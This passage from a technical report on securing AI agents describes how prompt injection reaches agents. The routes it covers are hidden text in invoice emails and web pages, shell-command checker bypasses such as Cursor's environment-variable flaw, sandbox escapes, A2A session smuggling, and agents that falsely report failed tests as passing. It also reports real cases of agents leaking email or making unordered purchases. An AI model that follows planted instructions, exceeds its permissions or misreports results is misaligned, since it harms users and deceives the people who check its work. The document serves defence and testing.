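A valid tag proves who signed a record, but the signer may have copied in a stranger's text without noticing, which makes the signer a confused deputy. Leong therefore adds a check on actions. Before calling the model, the software that runs the agent issues a capability token for the actions the task allows, such as deleting files in one named folder. The token carries the permission, as Hardy's tickets do, but the software never passes it to the model. When the model outputs a deletion request, the software reads the path and looks for a token that covers it. If there is none, the software refuses the request, even if the instruction to delete came from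 a correctly signed record.

Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using real files in an isolated test environment, and compared the files before and after each trial to see what had actually been deleted.

| Situation | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, outdated, reused or unsigned record | 750 | All rejected before the model ran |
| Signed record asking for a deletion, no token | 150 | 123 attempts, none carried out |
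| Signed record, token for one folder, target outside it | 108 | No deletion outside the folder |
| Signed record, token for one folder, target inside it | 42 | Deletion carried out in 31 trials |
| Deletion approved by the owner, with a token | 150 | Carried out in 120 trials |
| Harmless request to list or archive files | 150 | Model used a tool in 146 trials |

The third row includes a test of canonicalisation. In 36 trials, the requested path began in the permitted folder but passed through a link that led outside it. A check that compared only the path's text approved all 34 attempts. The check Leong enforced followed the link before comparing, and it refused all 34. If the software had relied on the text check, it would have deleted something outside the folder in 28 trials.

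Some owner-approved deletions were not completed, mainly because the test limited the length of answers. It cut off Claude's longer answers, so Claude completed only 25 of 50. With a higher limit, Claude completed 49 of 50, but it also carried out more of the deletions requested in planted text, and the total for the fourth row rose from 31 to 36.

### Why these are integration tests

No file outside a token's folder disappeared in any of the 1,350 trials. Leong calls the trials integration testing, which checks whether the parts of a system work together as designed, so the result doesn't establish an attack success rate of zero. The checks are deterministic, so software that correctly compares tags will reject a wrong one every time. More trials don't show that forging a tag is hard, because that depends on the strength of the HMAC method and on keeping the key secret.

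The models were useful because they produced the kinds of request that the software would meet in use, including the misleading paths. But the attempts to delete files outside the permitted folder came from only 16 prepared texts and three models, and no attacker adjusted them after seeing a refusal. Leong didn't test stolen tokens, simultaneous requests, or cases where the program that verifies a record reads it differently from the program that uses it. Only 33 of a further 473 attacks ran, while the other 440 never reached the checks and were recorded as blocked by design. Those 33 exposed one real bug, in which a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the freshness test because its calculated age was negative.

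The trials also exposed some gaps in coverage. Gemini three times called a code-running tool that was not on the list of tools requiring a token. The test environment only returned a dummy answer, but a real system with such a tool could have run the code without requiring a token. The file-listing tool accepted any path the model gave it.

The 31 deletions inside the permitted folder reflect a limit of the design rather than a bug. The token was valid whether or not the user wanted the action, as with a ticket for a shop customer's own order. How much this matters depends on what the token allows. For Cline's triage agent, the software could have issued a token for labelling the new issue and none for running programs. A malicious title might then have led the agent to mislabel the issue, which a maintainer could correct, but the attack could not have reached the cache.

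## Emails and web pages with text that only the machine reads

Anyone who opened a malicious issue in Cline's repository could have read its title, but emails, web pages and documents can contain text that software reads and people don't see. A person may check one of these carefully, find nothing wrong, and give it to an agent that also reads the hidden text.

### Two readings of one file

A web page or formatted email is a file that contains text and instructions for displaying it. A browser or mail program renders the file, which means it follows those instructions and draws the result, and the person reads the drawing. An agent usually gets its text from an extractor, a program that pulls characters out of the file and ignores most of the instructions about size, colour and position. The two readings can differ for several reasons:

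- Styling can shrink text until nobody can see it, give it the colour of the background, or place it off the screen.
- Some characters have no visible form. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that only affect how software handles their neighbours.
- Metadata describes a page or an image to other programs, and browsers don't normally display it.

Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that the way a tool extracts and prepares a file determines whether the hidden text reaches the model.

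Invisible characters can also hide words from software while leaving them readable to people. Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign whose senders put these characters inside financial words, so that a filter searching for the words found only fragments. Microsoft's search for such characters matched about 21,000 emails on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Microsoft had built the search to find prompt injection, but the messages it sampled contained no instructions to an AI.

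### The October 2026 emails

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that also targeted AI agents, which the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the recipient's organisation and usually wrote to its financial controller. They added an invented email thread and a discount that would soon expire.

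The senders used styling and invisible characters to hide an instruction for an agent to forward the email and its PDF to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same organisation. Forwarding an invoice to a colleague is routine, and a rule against sending mail outside the organisation would not have blocked it. Accounts payable would then have received the invoice from the controller's mailbox, so the controller would have appeared to have seen it.

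Trent does not report any agent forwarding one of these emails. When Sublime tested several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised it and recommended reporting the message.

Earlier emails with hidden text had mostly targeted security filters. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 whose hidden text told a language model to classify it as benign. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to influence such verdicts made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime had seen in real attacks. Some phishers hid harmless filler text for the same purpose. Wescott, who had come across a few dozen cases in a week, told IT Brew, "We did not see it work." Someone still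 has to act on a bad email after it gets past a filter, whereas the October senders wanted the agent itself to act.

Barracuda, another email security company, published a similar finding on 7 October. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) says Barracuda's sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same address as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. A person who opened the password-protected attachment risked having credentials stolen or malware installed. If the person ignored the email, hidden text could still lead an AI assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no assistant that followed the hidden text.

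In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. Arntz observes that the attacker's request would then reach the employee as the assistant's own recommendation. Barracuda advises companies to require human approval for such changes. That only helps if the approver checks the supplier's details somewhere other than the assistant's summary.

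In other cases, agents have obeyed the instructions. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026) describes how an untrusted email manipulated an email assistant that had been asked to summarise recent mail. The assistant sent the contents of dozens of sensitive messages to an attacker's online form. A security rule let it load images from a Google domain, but that domain also hosts forms that store whatever they receive. Like Agentforce's list of trusted addresses, the rule checked the domain name but not who would receive the data. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

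In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported on two malicious websites that hid instructions for agents off-screen or in metadata. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Zscaler's test of the sites on its own agent with 26 different models. One site posed as software documentation and presented a $3 licence as the fix for an error, and four models paid for it. The other site imitated a cryptocurrency service, and two models rated it as legitimate. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, no model rated the imitation as legitimate.

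### Saxton's page about bin collections

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested whether hidden instructions would reach the models in a home system of several agents, and what the system would then do. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI readers, five hidden and one visible. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell Saxton that the £52 subscription was free.

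The extractor left out two of the six, a comment in the page's code and an image's description, so neither reached a model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text. They were the visible note and three passages that styling had hidden from people.

Saxton asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run programs, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct price and collection days, and listed the four instructions as untrusted text without acting on them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, sent mail and extra agents, and found none.

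Saxton doesn't rely on this result, since the next page will be worded differently, and calls a refusal that the model chooses "a behaviour, not a control". Saxton's control is a small program that runs before every tool call and checks whether the model has read a web page in the current conversation. If it has, then for the rest of the run the program refuses any call that would write, send or execute something. The program doesn't look for hidden text, so new ways of hiding text make no difference.

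The bin page never triggered this program, because no model attempted a forbidden call. The evidence that it works comes from separate tests that replay tool calls with and without an earlier page visit. Saxton repeats these tests after every settings change, because more than one settings file can declare such programs.

The rule is coarse because it stops an agent from reading a web page and then saving a file in the same run, even when its task requires both. The obvious workaround is to have the context that read the page pass its answer to another that can write, but the page may still influence the second context through that answer. A check limited to whether the second context has read a page would miss this.

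### Howard's sixth problem

Saxton's hidden instructions had nothing to do with bins, which may have made them easier to recognise. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes an experiment in which some of the hidden text fitted the task. Howard gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. A PDF can contain machine-readable text separate from the visible page, so that people can search it and assistive software can read it aloud. The quiz had two versions that looked identical, with five problems and an optional challenge. In one version, the machine-readable text also contained a sixth problem and several requests addressed to an AI, including one to identify its provider and version.

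Given the altered version, neither assistant revealed its identity in the answer sheet or complied with a hidden request for a cryptographic signature. But both correctly solved the sixth problem. Claude noted that the problem was not on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex said it treated embedded notes to an AI as document content, not instructions, but it still answered the extra problem.

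Howard ran each assistant once on each version and didn't control how they processed the PDF, so the experiment doesn't establish a failure rate. Both assistants rejected text hidden from the reader when it looked like an order to an AI, but wrongly accepted it when it looked like more of the assignment. An extra algebra problem is harmless, but hidden text in an invoice might add a charge that the person approving it never saw.

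### Cleaning and comparing the text

A validator can examine incoming text before the model reads it. It first normalises the text, converting different ways of storing the same visible words into one standard form. Microsoft advises doing this before searching for suspicious words, so that a filter can find words split by invisible characters. As with the canonicalisation of tool calls, the model must then receive the same text that the filter checked.

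The validator then removes or flags characters with no legitimate use in that kind of text. Removal would have deleted the hidden instruction from the October invoice emails. Flagging preserves the evidence, and Microsoft considers these characters a strong warning sign because they are rare in ordinary mail. GitHub (2025) displays a warning on source files that contain hidden characters and asks the reader to check, in an editor that shows them, that they are necessary. An agent working unattended has no reader to make that check, so its validator would have to remove the characters or hold the file back.

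Invisible characters also have legitimate uses, so filtering them takes some care. Microsoft's first search flagged every message containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emoji contain the same invisible characters that attackers use. Even after Microsoft excluded the flags, most matches before the February campaign were harmless, and many came from security products or researchers forwarding test messages. Persian spelling uses another invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, so a validator that deleted every invisible character would damage ordinary Persian text.

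Character checks don't catch ordinary letters hidden by styling, or Howard's sixth problem. To catch these, the validator can render the file as an image, read it with optical character recognition, and compare the result with the extracted text. Microsoft's email filter can already turn a message into an image and analyse the words that appear. A comparison would show that Howard's PDF contained six problems and the printed page only five. It would also turn up harmless differences, such as image descriptions for blind readers, menus that open only on a click, and recognition errors. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove an attack, but it is a good reason to withhold the extra text from the agent or ask a person about it.

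Finally, the validator records where the text came from and keeps that record with anything the agent derives from it. It has to store the record outside the text, because models don't reliably respect role tags. If the agent later proposes to forward an invoice, a check on that action, such as Santos-Grueiro's, can take into account that the request came from an outside sender.

Trent suggests testing the whole arrangement by sending messages with known injection patterns to a test mailbox and confirming that the agent forwards nothing. This tests the extractor and the agent's tools together, but only against known hiding methods.

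### Instructions in plain sight

Arntz quotes Apollo Raines, who develops an AI code-review service, as saying that every vendor should strip hidden content but that doing so is "an arms race", because each new encoding trick opens another hole. Even a validator that stripped all hidden content would let visible text through. In *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, Ahmed (2026) reports experiments by the security company Forcepoint with six test emails. Forged content in an email thread changed an AI-generated summary even without hidden text or anything that resembled a command. Normalising that text would have changed nothing important, and comparing it with the rendered page would have shown no mismatch.

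Some of Forcepoint's emails were padded with 30 blank lines. Text below such a gap is visible to a comparison program, but many people would stop reading before reaching it.

The October invoice emails also contained a visible forged thread. If a validator had removed the hidden instruction, an agent would still have read what looked like a conversation with the chief executive about an invoice due for payment. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* acknowledges that no complete technical solution exists. It recommends cleaning the input, separating privileges, limiting the data a model can access and requiring human confirmation for sensitive actions.

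Because the text of those emails could not show whether the company owed $88,000, a validator would need to look for a matching order in the company's own records, as the shop's validator did with Leo's refund.

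## Shell-command checks in coding agents

A validator can interpret a command differently from the program that runs it, much as a person and an agent can find different text in the same email. Coding agents often face this problem because they do much of their work through a shell, a program that takes lines of text and starts other programs.

### From text to a running program

A line of shell text is a small program in its own language. The shell works through it roughly as follows:

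1. It divides the text into commands, and each command into words.
2. It replaces some of the words with other text, such as a stored value, a list of matching file names or the output of another command.
3. It connects the command's input and output to files or to other programs.
4. It carries out the command itself or asks the operating system to start a program. The program receives a list of arguments and an environment, which is a set of named settings that programs consult when they start.

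The program then interprets its arguments by its own rules. A tool known for reading files may have an option that writes a file.

Most coding agents check a command's text before the shell interprets it. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A denylist names commands the agent must never run, an allowlist names commands it may run without asking, and everything else goes to the user or to a second model. Canonicalisation is meant to prevent the checker from approving one command while the shell runs another, which can happen if the checker divides the text differently from the shell or doesn't work out what a word will become.

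*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) measured the mismatch between checker and shell in eight coding agents. Each agent checked a command with its own parser and then gave the original text to a shell. Li ran each test input through the product's unmodified checker. Li also ran it in Bash inside an isolated container and recorded which programs started and which files changed. An input counted as a violation if the checker allowed it and its effects broke the policy.

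In two products, a fault in a shared parsing library hid a second command from the checker. In a more widespread problem, the checker and the shell parsed the command the same way, but the command used a permitted inspection tool that could also write a file or start another program. Each checker allowed between 9 and 47 of these 55 cases. One product allowed 20 of them even though it had hand-written rules for 15 tools.

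When Li had two models operate the eight products, forbidden effects occurred in all 16 combinations of model and product. In 14 of them, the user had set restrictions that should have prevented the effect. Li gave the models the test commands directly, so the trials show that the gaps exist in working products but not how often an attacker would succeed. Li also counted 171 public advisories about bypassed command approval between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them for OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed.

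### Why command lists stay incomplete

A denylist of commands is as hard to keep complete as the list of sensitive files that Hardy rejected, because many commands can produce the same effect and a rule matches only a command's wording. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from projects on GitHub and used a language model to propose other ways to produce the effects each list was evidently meant to block. They considered only operations on files, and ran the proposals in an isolated environment to see which worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete. Completing a list aimed at specific operations would take 217 more commands on average.

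Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, followed one such list through five weeks of use. The list protected only two paths, a directory and a file, yet it grew from 10 command names to 128, then 141, then 145. The last revision added no names but corrected the list's handling of 15 commands, which it had blocked for the directory but not for the file.

Users can't be relied on to catch the dangerous commands that these lists miss. Chen and Lin cite a figure that users accept 93% of approval requests, and conclude that asking for permission now largely amounts to granting it. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey published in June 2026, judged ten of eleven open-source agents exposed. Of those ten, five had command filters that failed at least one test, three had no filter, and two relied on a sandbox that users could switch off.

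### Cursor's allowlist

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its users could let the agent run commands automatically and keep an allowlist of commands that needed no approval. In two flaws found in 2025, the checker likewise misread the text of a command and let an unlisted one through. The CVE Program (2025) recorded one flaw, and HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes the other.

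The CVE Program's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), which refers to Cursor's own advisory, describes CVE-2026-22708, a flaw disclosed on 14 January 2026. The allowlist was supposed to cover every command the agent ran, but it did not apply to certain built-ins, which are commands the shell carries out itself without starting a program. The agent could run these without approval even if they were not on the list, and use them to set, change or remove environment variables.

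Lisichkin (2026), in *The Agent Security Paradox*, traces the omission to a second check on Cursor's server, which tested whether a command was an executable program. That check treated the shell built-ins as safe, so even an empty allowlist did not stop them.

Text planted in a file or on a web page could therefore lead the agent to change a setting without the user seeing anything. Later the user would approve an ordinary command, or it would run automatically because it was on the allowlist. The command would start a program that read the altered setting and ran the attacker's code. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, points out that the approval prompt was accurate and the command harmless. Reading the command more closely would not have helped, because the setting had already been changed. Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, also found variants that needed no approval at any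 stage.

Security researchers described attacks through environment settings in 2020, but at that time an attacker usually needed access to the victim's machine. An agent that follows instructions in what it reads can change those settings for an attacker without that access. The register rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. On the day of disclosure, a US government assessment attached to the entry recorded no exploitation.

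Pillar reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix, version 2.3, in January. Cursor now asks for approval whenever its server cannot classify a command. This brings the check closer to failing closed, although the user still has to recognise a dangerous request. An allowlisted program also still depends on whatever settings it finds, and Lisichkin warns that people with predictable allowlists remain at risk.

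Even before the disclosure, Cursor had written that it did not consider the allowlist a security control. In documentation from September 2026, it calls all its modes for running commands "best-effort guardrails". Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the default it has recommended since May 2026, which still runs allowlisted calls immediately. This mode runs other shell commands in a sandbox where possible and sends the remaining calls to a classifier. Cursor acknowledges that the classifier, a small language model, can make mistakes in both directions.

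### Reading the command more fully

One fix is to make the checker imitate the shell more closely. *CARE* (2026) describes a validator that rewrites a command into a plainer form, undoing common disguises, and then scores the result on its structure, meaning, paths and resemblance to known patterns. The validator refuses a command that it cannot parse if the command also contains a high-risk word. If a command's score falls between two thresholds, the validator passes it to a language model to decide. In one example, a developer's agent issued a command to copy finished files to another server. The score fell in this middle range, and the model allowed the command.

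This approach must accurately reproduce the shell's behaviour, which varies between shells. *CARE* does not fully cover shells whose built-in commands don't follow the usual standard. The approach also requires knowing what each program does with its options, which is where most of the checkers in Li's tests did worst.

A more cautious parser prompts users for approval more often. Li tested the checkers on 161 harmless commands that only read information and 316 commands that did more than read. Under matching policies, checkers that flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless commands for approval let through between 12 and 53 of the others. The two that let through only 2 flagged 17% and 23% of the harmless commands. If users approve nearly every request anyway, some of the extra prompts add no protection.

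A fuller parser would address the Cursor flaw only if it recognised commands that change the environment and accounted for those changes when judging later commands. Cursor's fix does the first of these by asking the user about commands it cannot classify.

### Leaving out the shell

The operating system can start a program without shell text by taking the program and its arguments as separate fields, much like a parameterised query. A validator can check those fields and pass the same ones on, so no second program interprets shell text.

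Coding agents are used to writing shell text, so Li built ShellPlan, which accepts a limited part of the Bash language and converts it into such fields. Let s be the text of a command. An ordinary checker decides on rules(parse(s)), but the shell then runs s. ShellPlan computes

P = compile(s),

decides on rules(P), and executes P. Li proved that if the rules refuse P, none of its commands start. If they accept it, ShellPlan starts only programs that have passed its checks, apart from a few fixed read-only probes that it uses for checking, and it never passes any of the text to a shell.

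Separate fields don't determine what a program will do with its arguments. An early version of ShellPlan still allowed 32 of the 55 cases involving inspection tools. Li therefore added specifications for 20 common tools, listing the options and number of arguments each tool may receive. ShellPlan refers anything outside a specification to the user. Two code reviews then found a total of 14 security faults. A third round ran 21 attacks against the repaired version, and all of them failed.

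The finished version admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. Li also gave ten models tasks with no person available to approve anything. Without a validator, 62 of 90 attacks succeeded, and with ShellPlan none did. The models completed 74 of 100 ordinary tasks with ShellPlan, down from 93 without a validator. The six strongest models dropped from 60 to 56 out of 60. The four smaller models dropped from 33 to 18 out of 40 because they were worse at finding another way after a refusal.

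ShellPlan's main weakness is coverage. In recordings of real agents' work, it admitted 61% of read-only steps. It admitted none of one agent's read-only steps because that agent began every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

ShellPlan lets a command add only harmless settings, such as language and time zone. But Li's guarantee about which files and programs a command can affect assumes that the environment ShellPlan inherits is trustworthy. If an attacker has already altered that environment by another route, the second kind of failure remains possible. The guarantee also excludes programs without a specification, such as a project's own tests, which can run any code they contain.

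### Checking the effect

A validator can also judge a command by what it would do instead of how it is worded. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a design in which one component converts the command into an operation, the objects it would affect and the identity of the program. This component also follows links to find where each path leads. A separate component then applies the policy to that description. If the first component can't determine the effect, the policy doesn't automatically allow the command.

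Jing compared the files before and after running 65 test commands. Twenty-five had effects outside the permitted area without the validator, and none did with it. The validator blocked no harmless commands. Jing also deliberately introduced 50 faults into the validator to check its test cases, which detected 46. One of the four they missed left a tool off the list of privileged tools.

An approval in Jing's system works once and applies only to the same operation on the same objects, an idea that Santos-Grueiro's validator extends. But Jing's system can't carry the result of one statement forward to the next, so it can't account for changes that an earlier command made to the environment. It also doesn't detect effects outside the file system, such as a message sent over the network.

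Some checks have to come even later, as Roy's problem shows. Roy's agent works on a physics program that includes confidential files. The compiler has to read these files, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads leaves the machine. Roy compared the agent's command rules with its sandbox on 15 ways of reading a protected file. Both covered two, only the sandbox covered seven, only the rules covered one, and neither covered five. Roy derived most of this from documentation and reasoning, and had seen only two of the routes refused in practice.

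A shell command names a program, but only the program's request to open a file identifies the file being read. Roy therefore argues for checking each request when it is made, taking into account which program will receive the contents. This requires control over the operating system that an ordinary user lacks. A compiler that is allowed to read a confidential file may still quote a line from it in an error message to the agent, so the compiler's output needs a separate filter.

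### Confining the process

A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses that a process can reach, whatever command started it. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company chose sandboxing over a more detailed allowlist. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, February 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop for approval 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that about a third of requests on supported systems used the sandbox at the time.

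Lisichkin would replace allowlists with isolation. Docker acknowledges that the attacker's code in the January attack would still have run inside a sandbox. With Docker's product, the code could not have copied the file of login keys, because that file stays outside the sandbox. But Docker forwards a connection to the keys so that ordinary work can continue, and the code could have used that connection while the sandbox was running. Willison quotes a stricter rule from Anthropic: credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be stolen from it.

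An attack can also escape a sandbox if a tool outside later trusts a file written inside. In July 2026 Pillar described such escapes in four coding agents. The code editor Zed forbids its agent to write to a project's version-control directory because scripts placed there can run outside the sandbox.

The sandbox also has to stay on when a command passes another check. In one product that Li tested, a read-only sandbox prevented lasting changes in all 55 inspection-tool cases. When the user also added rules allowing those tools, commands that matched a rule ran without the sandbox, and 39 of the 55 got through. ShellPlan never loosens the surrounding sandbox when it approves a command.

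Li tested a sandbox that permitted writing in the project. It protected all eight version-control targets and allowed all 20 changes to ordinary project files, as its settings required. A developer might have wanted only some of those changes, but the sandbox had no information about what the developer had asked for. If the shop's refund agent ran in a sandbox, it would still need a connection to the refund service, and Leo's £240 could leave through that connection.

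## Signed messages and payment orders between agents

A sandboxed agent still needs some outside connections, and the program at the other end may also be an agent. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated how a malicious agent can exploit such a connection. It built two agents that communicated over Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol that lets agents from different organisations find each other, hand over tasks and hold conversations that both sides remember. One was a financial assistant with access to a user's portfolio and a tool for buying shares, and the other was a malicious research assistant.

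The user asked for a briefing on AI market news, and the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant, which inserted requests of its own before answering. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked apparently harmless clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the final news summary.

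Unit 42 named the technique agent session smuggling. The research assistant would have passed an identity check because it was the agent the financial assistant had contacted. Unit 42 attributes the attack's success to the trust agents place in their partners, not to a flaw in A2A, and thinks the same could happen under any protocol that keeps a conversation's history. It had not seen the technique in a real attack.

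In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) converted the A2A specification into a formal model and identified eleven weaknesses in the protocol itself. They are working on these weaknesses with the protocol's steering committee. But even a flawless protocol would let a legitimate participant ask for things it has no right to.

According to Unit 42, the most effective defence is for the user to confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a push notification. With this defence, the financial assistant's software would have paused before the purchase and shown the user an order for ten shares. Unit 42 also suggests comparing each incoming instruction with the user's original request and ending the conversation if the two diverge. This might catch a share purchase in a conversation about news, but it would be less likely to catch clarifying questions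 that sound relevant. Showing the user the agent's activity as it happens helps only if the user is watching. Agents could also present signed AgentCards, documents that state who an agent is and what it can do. These prevent impersonation, but Unit 42 acknowledges that they do not stop someone from subverting a trusted agent.

### What a signature establishes

Software signs a message by combining the message's exact bytes with a private key that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's holder signed those bytes and that nobody has changed them since. Unlike the HMAC tags in Kodathala's and Leong's designs, a signature doesn't require both sides to share a secret, so organisations with no prior arrangement can verify each other's messages.

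The signature check does not cover whether the message is true or whether the signer had the right to send it. If the research assistant had signed a statement that the user wanted ten shares, the signature would have been valid. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that a lying agent can sign its lie with its own key.

Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, write the missing condition as a formula. For a message x and an action a that somebody wants to base on it,

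Auth(x, a) = Valid(x) ∧ Allowed(x, a).

Valid(x) means that message x meets the protocol's identity and format requirements. Allowed(x, a) means that the sender's role and the current task give x authority over action a. A signature is evidence for Valid(x) but not for Allowed(x, a).

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a participant with ordinary privileges satisfies only the first condition. They built 975 pairs of tasks, each pair identical except for one property that the participant controlled. The false message or description often had its immediate effect in 90% or more of trials, but that effect led to harm in the task at rates from 7.1% to 100%, depending on what later agents did. For example, one agent might check the approval record and hold a payment that another would release. On finance tasks, a guard that compared a message's proposed use with its sender's role and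 the task lowered the average attack success rate from 86.1% to 53.8%, but the agents also completed somewhat fewer tasks.

### A test with 712 lies

Ghosh measured how many false messages existing checks let through. The test set has 926 messages from runs in which test suites really passed or failed, programs fetched web pages and wrote files, and human approvers answered requests. In 712 of the messages, the sender lies. It may report a failed test as a success, cite a genuine record of a different event, repeat an old message or present an expired permission. Ghosh labelled each message from what had happened, not from any verifier's answer.

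A receiver could combine three existing checks. RFC 9421 is a standard for signing web requests, which Ghosh paired with a time limit and a memory of earlier messages to catch repeats. SCITT is a standard for confirming that a record is in a log the receiver trusts. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay on someone's behalf. Ghosh compared these checks with a new protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM).

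| Receiver's check | Lies accepted, of 712 | Honest messages rejected, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain A2A) | 712 | 0 |
| RFC 9421 | 682 | 0 |
| SCITT | 550 | 0 |
| AP2 | 504 | 16 |
| RFC 9421, SCITT and AP2 together | 365 | 16 |
| PCM | 10 | 2 |

A receiver that required messages to pass all three existing checks (RFC 9421, SCITT and AP2) still accepted 51.3% of the lies (365). RFC 9421 confirmed who sent each message, but this didn't expose the lies because the sender was the one lying. SCITT confirmed that a cited record existed but had no rule for judging whether it supported the claim. Most of the lies AP2 caught were false approvals and permissions. It let through all 450 lies about tests, web hosts and files because those messages contained no mandate to check.

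The combination rejected 16 honest messages. Eight relied on permissions that one agent had passed to another, which AP2 does not support. The other eight failed because of a limitation in Ghosh's model of AP2.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AP2, which is not meant to detect false test results. Ghosh also built the receivers from the protocols' specifications rather than running their actual software. AP2 rejected 63 of the false approvals only because the test messages lacked values that the model needed, so it could have accepted as many as 567. The 51.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often deployed systems would accept false approvals, but it is good evidence that adding checks does not help when none of them compares the claim with what happened.

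### How PCM ties a claim to a record

In Ghosh's main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81 and claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for that order. PCM makes the receiving agent's software check this claim as follows:

1. The sending agent submits its tool calls to a separate service, the signer, which holds the keys and keeps a log that the agent cannot write to. For calls that matter, another program runs the tool and reports the result, so the log does not depend on the agent's word.
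2. The agent attaches the records that support its claim to the message. The signer then signs the whole message in that agent's name.
3. The receiver verifies the signature, confirms that the records belong to the log, and checks whether they establish what the claim says.

The log is a Merkle tree, which lets the receiver check one record without seeing the rest. Software computes a digest of every record, then combines the digests in pairs until one remains, which the signer signs. To show that a record belongs to a log of n records, the sender supplies the record and at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ other digests, and the receiver uses them to recompute the signed digest. This takes up to four digests for a log of nine records and up to 20 for a log of a million. If anyone has altered the record, the result will not match the signed digest.

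Each claim is proven, unproven or failed. A claim fails if it is malformed, or if its evidence does not verify or shows something other than what was claimed. A claim is unproven if it has no evidence or rests only on the agent's own report. Ghosh advises receivers to treat an unproven claim as the sender's word and not to act on it as fact.

Approvals needed particular care because an agent names its own calls. It could give a harmless file operation a name that sounds like a refund, get Alice to approve it, and cite her approval. PCM therefore requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the request she answered, and the call that the request described. It also has to establish that the approval covers the present request. An early version left this to the receiver, and six lies got through. In one kind, the sender cited approval of a $5 refund to support a request for $50.

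The request carries a signed grant of permission that, like Leong's capability tokens, limits what the holder may do. Alice's grant covers refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. If a grant allows an agent to pass it on, the next agent's terms can be narrower but never wider.

PCM rejected 626 of the 712 lies and marked 76 as unproven. All ten that it accepted relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a test suite's earlier pass, although the suite had failed after a later code change. In the other five, the sender cited the old contents of an overwritten file. PCM can prove that an event happened but not that nothing has undone it since. A receiver can reduce this problem by refusing old evidence.

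Ghosh designed both PCM and the test. On the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then repaired three faults in PCM, added messages to check the repairs, and ran the test again. A set of lies written by somebody else would be a stronger test.

### The price of a closed list

PCM can prove only four types of claim: that a test command passed, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a web host, and that it wrote a file with particular contents. A claim that a parcel has arrived, for instance, fits none of these types, so PCM cannot prove it. Anyone adding a type has to write exact rules for all three results and test cases for each. With rules this exact, two separately written verifiers agreed on all 926 messages, so a dishonest agent cannot gain by choosing the more lenient one.

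The strict rules also affect honest senders. A test command must begin with one of 42 listed word sequences and contain no character that a shell might interpret differently from the verifier, which avoids the mismatches that Li found in coding agents. PCM rejected two honest messages because the log recorded a fetch as a failure when the agent had reached the web host but received a "not found" response. It also marked 12 honest messages as unproven because they cited an approval without asking PCM to check that it covered the request.

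Another 35 messages were true but used unusual spellings of addresses, file names or numbers. PCM accepted five of them, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 18. When it marks an address as unproven, it tells the sender how to write it. A message with one claim is typically seven to 13 times as large as the same request without proof, and the sender waits about a second for the log to catch up. Verification takes about a millisecond.

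PCM still requires trust, but in the signer instead of the agent. Anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge messages, grants and records. A deceived agent can still request anything its grants allow. In Unit 42's second demonstration, the deceived agent already had the tool for buying shares. Proof attached to the research assistant's messages would have prevented the purchase only if the software running that tool had blocked any purchase without a grant from the user.

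### Mandates in AP2

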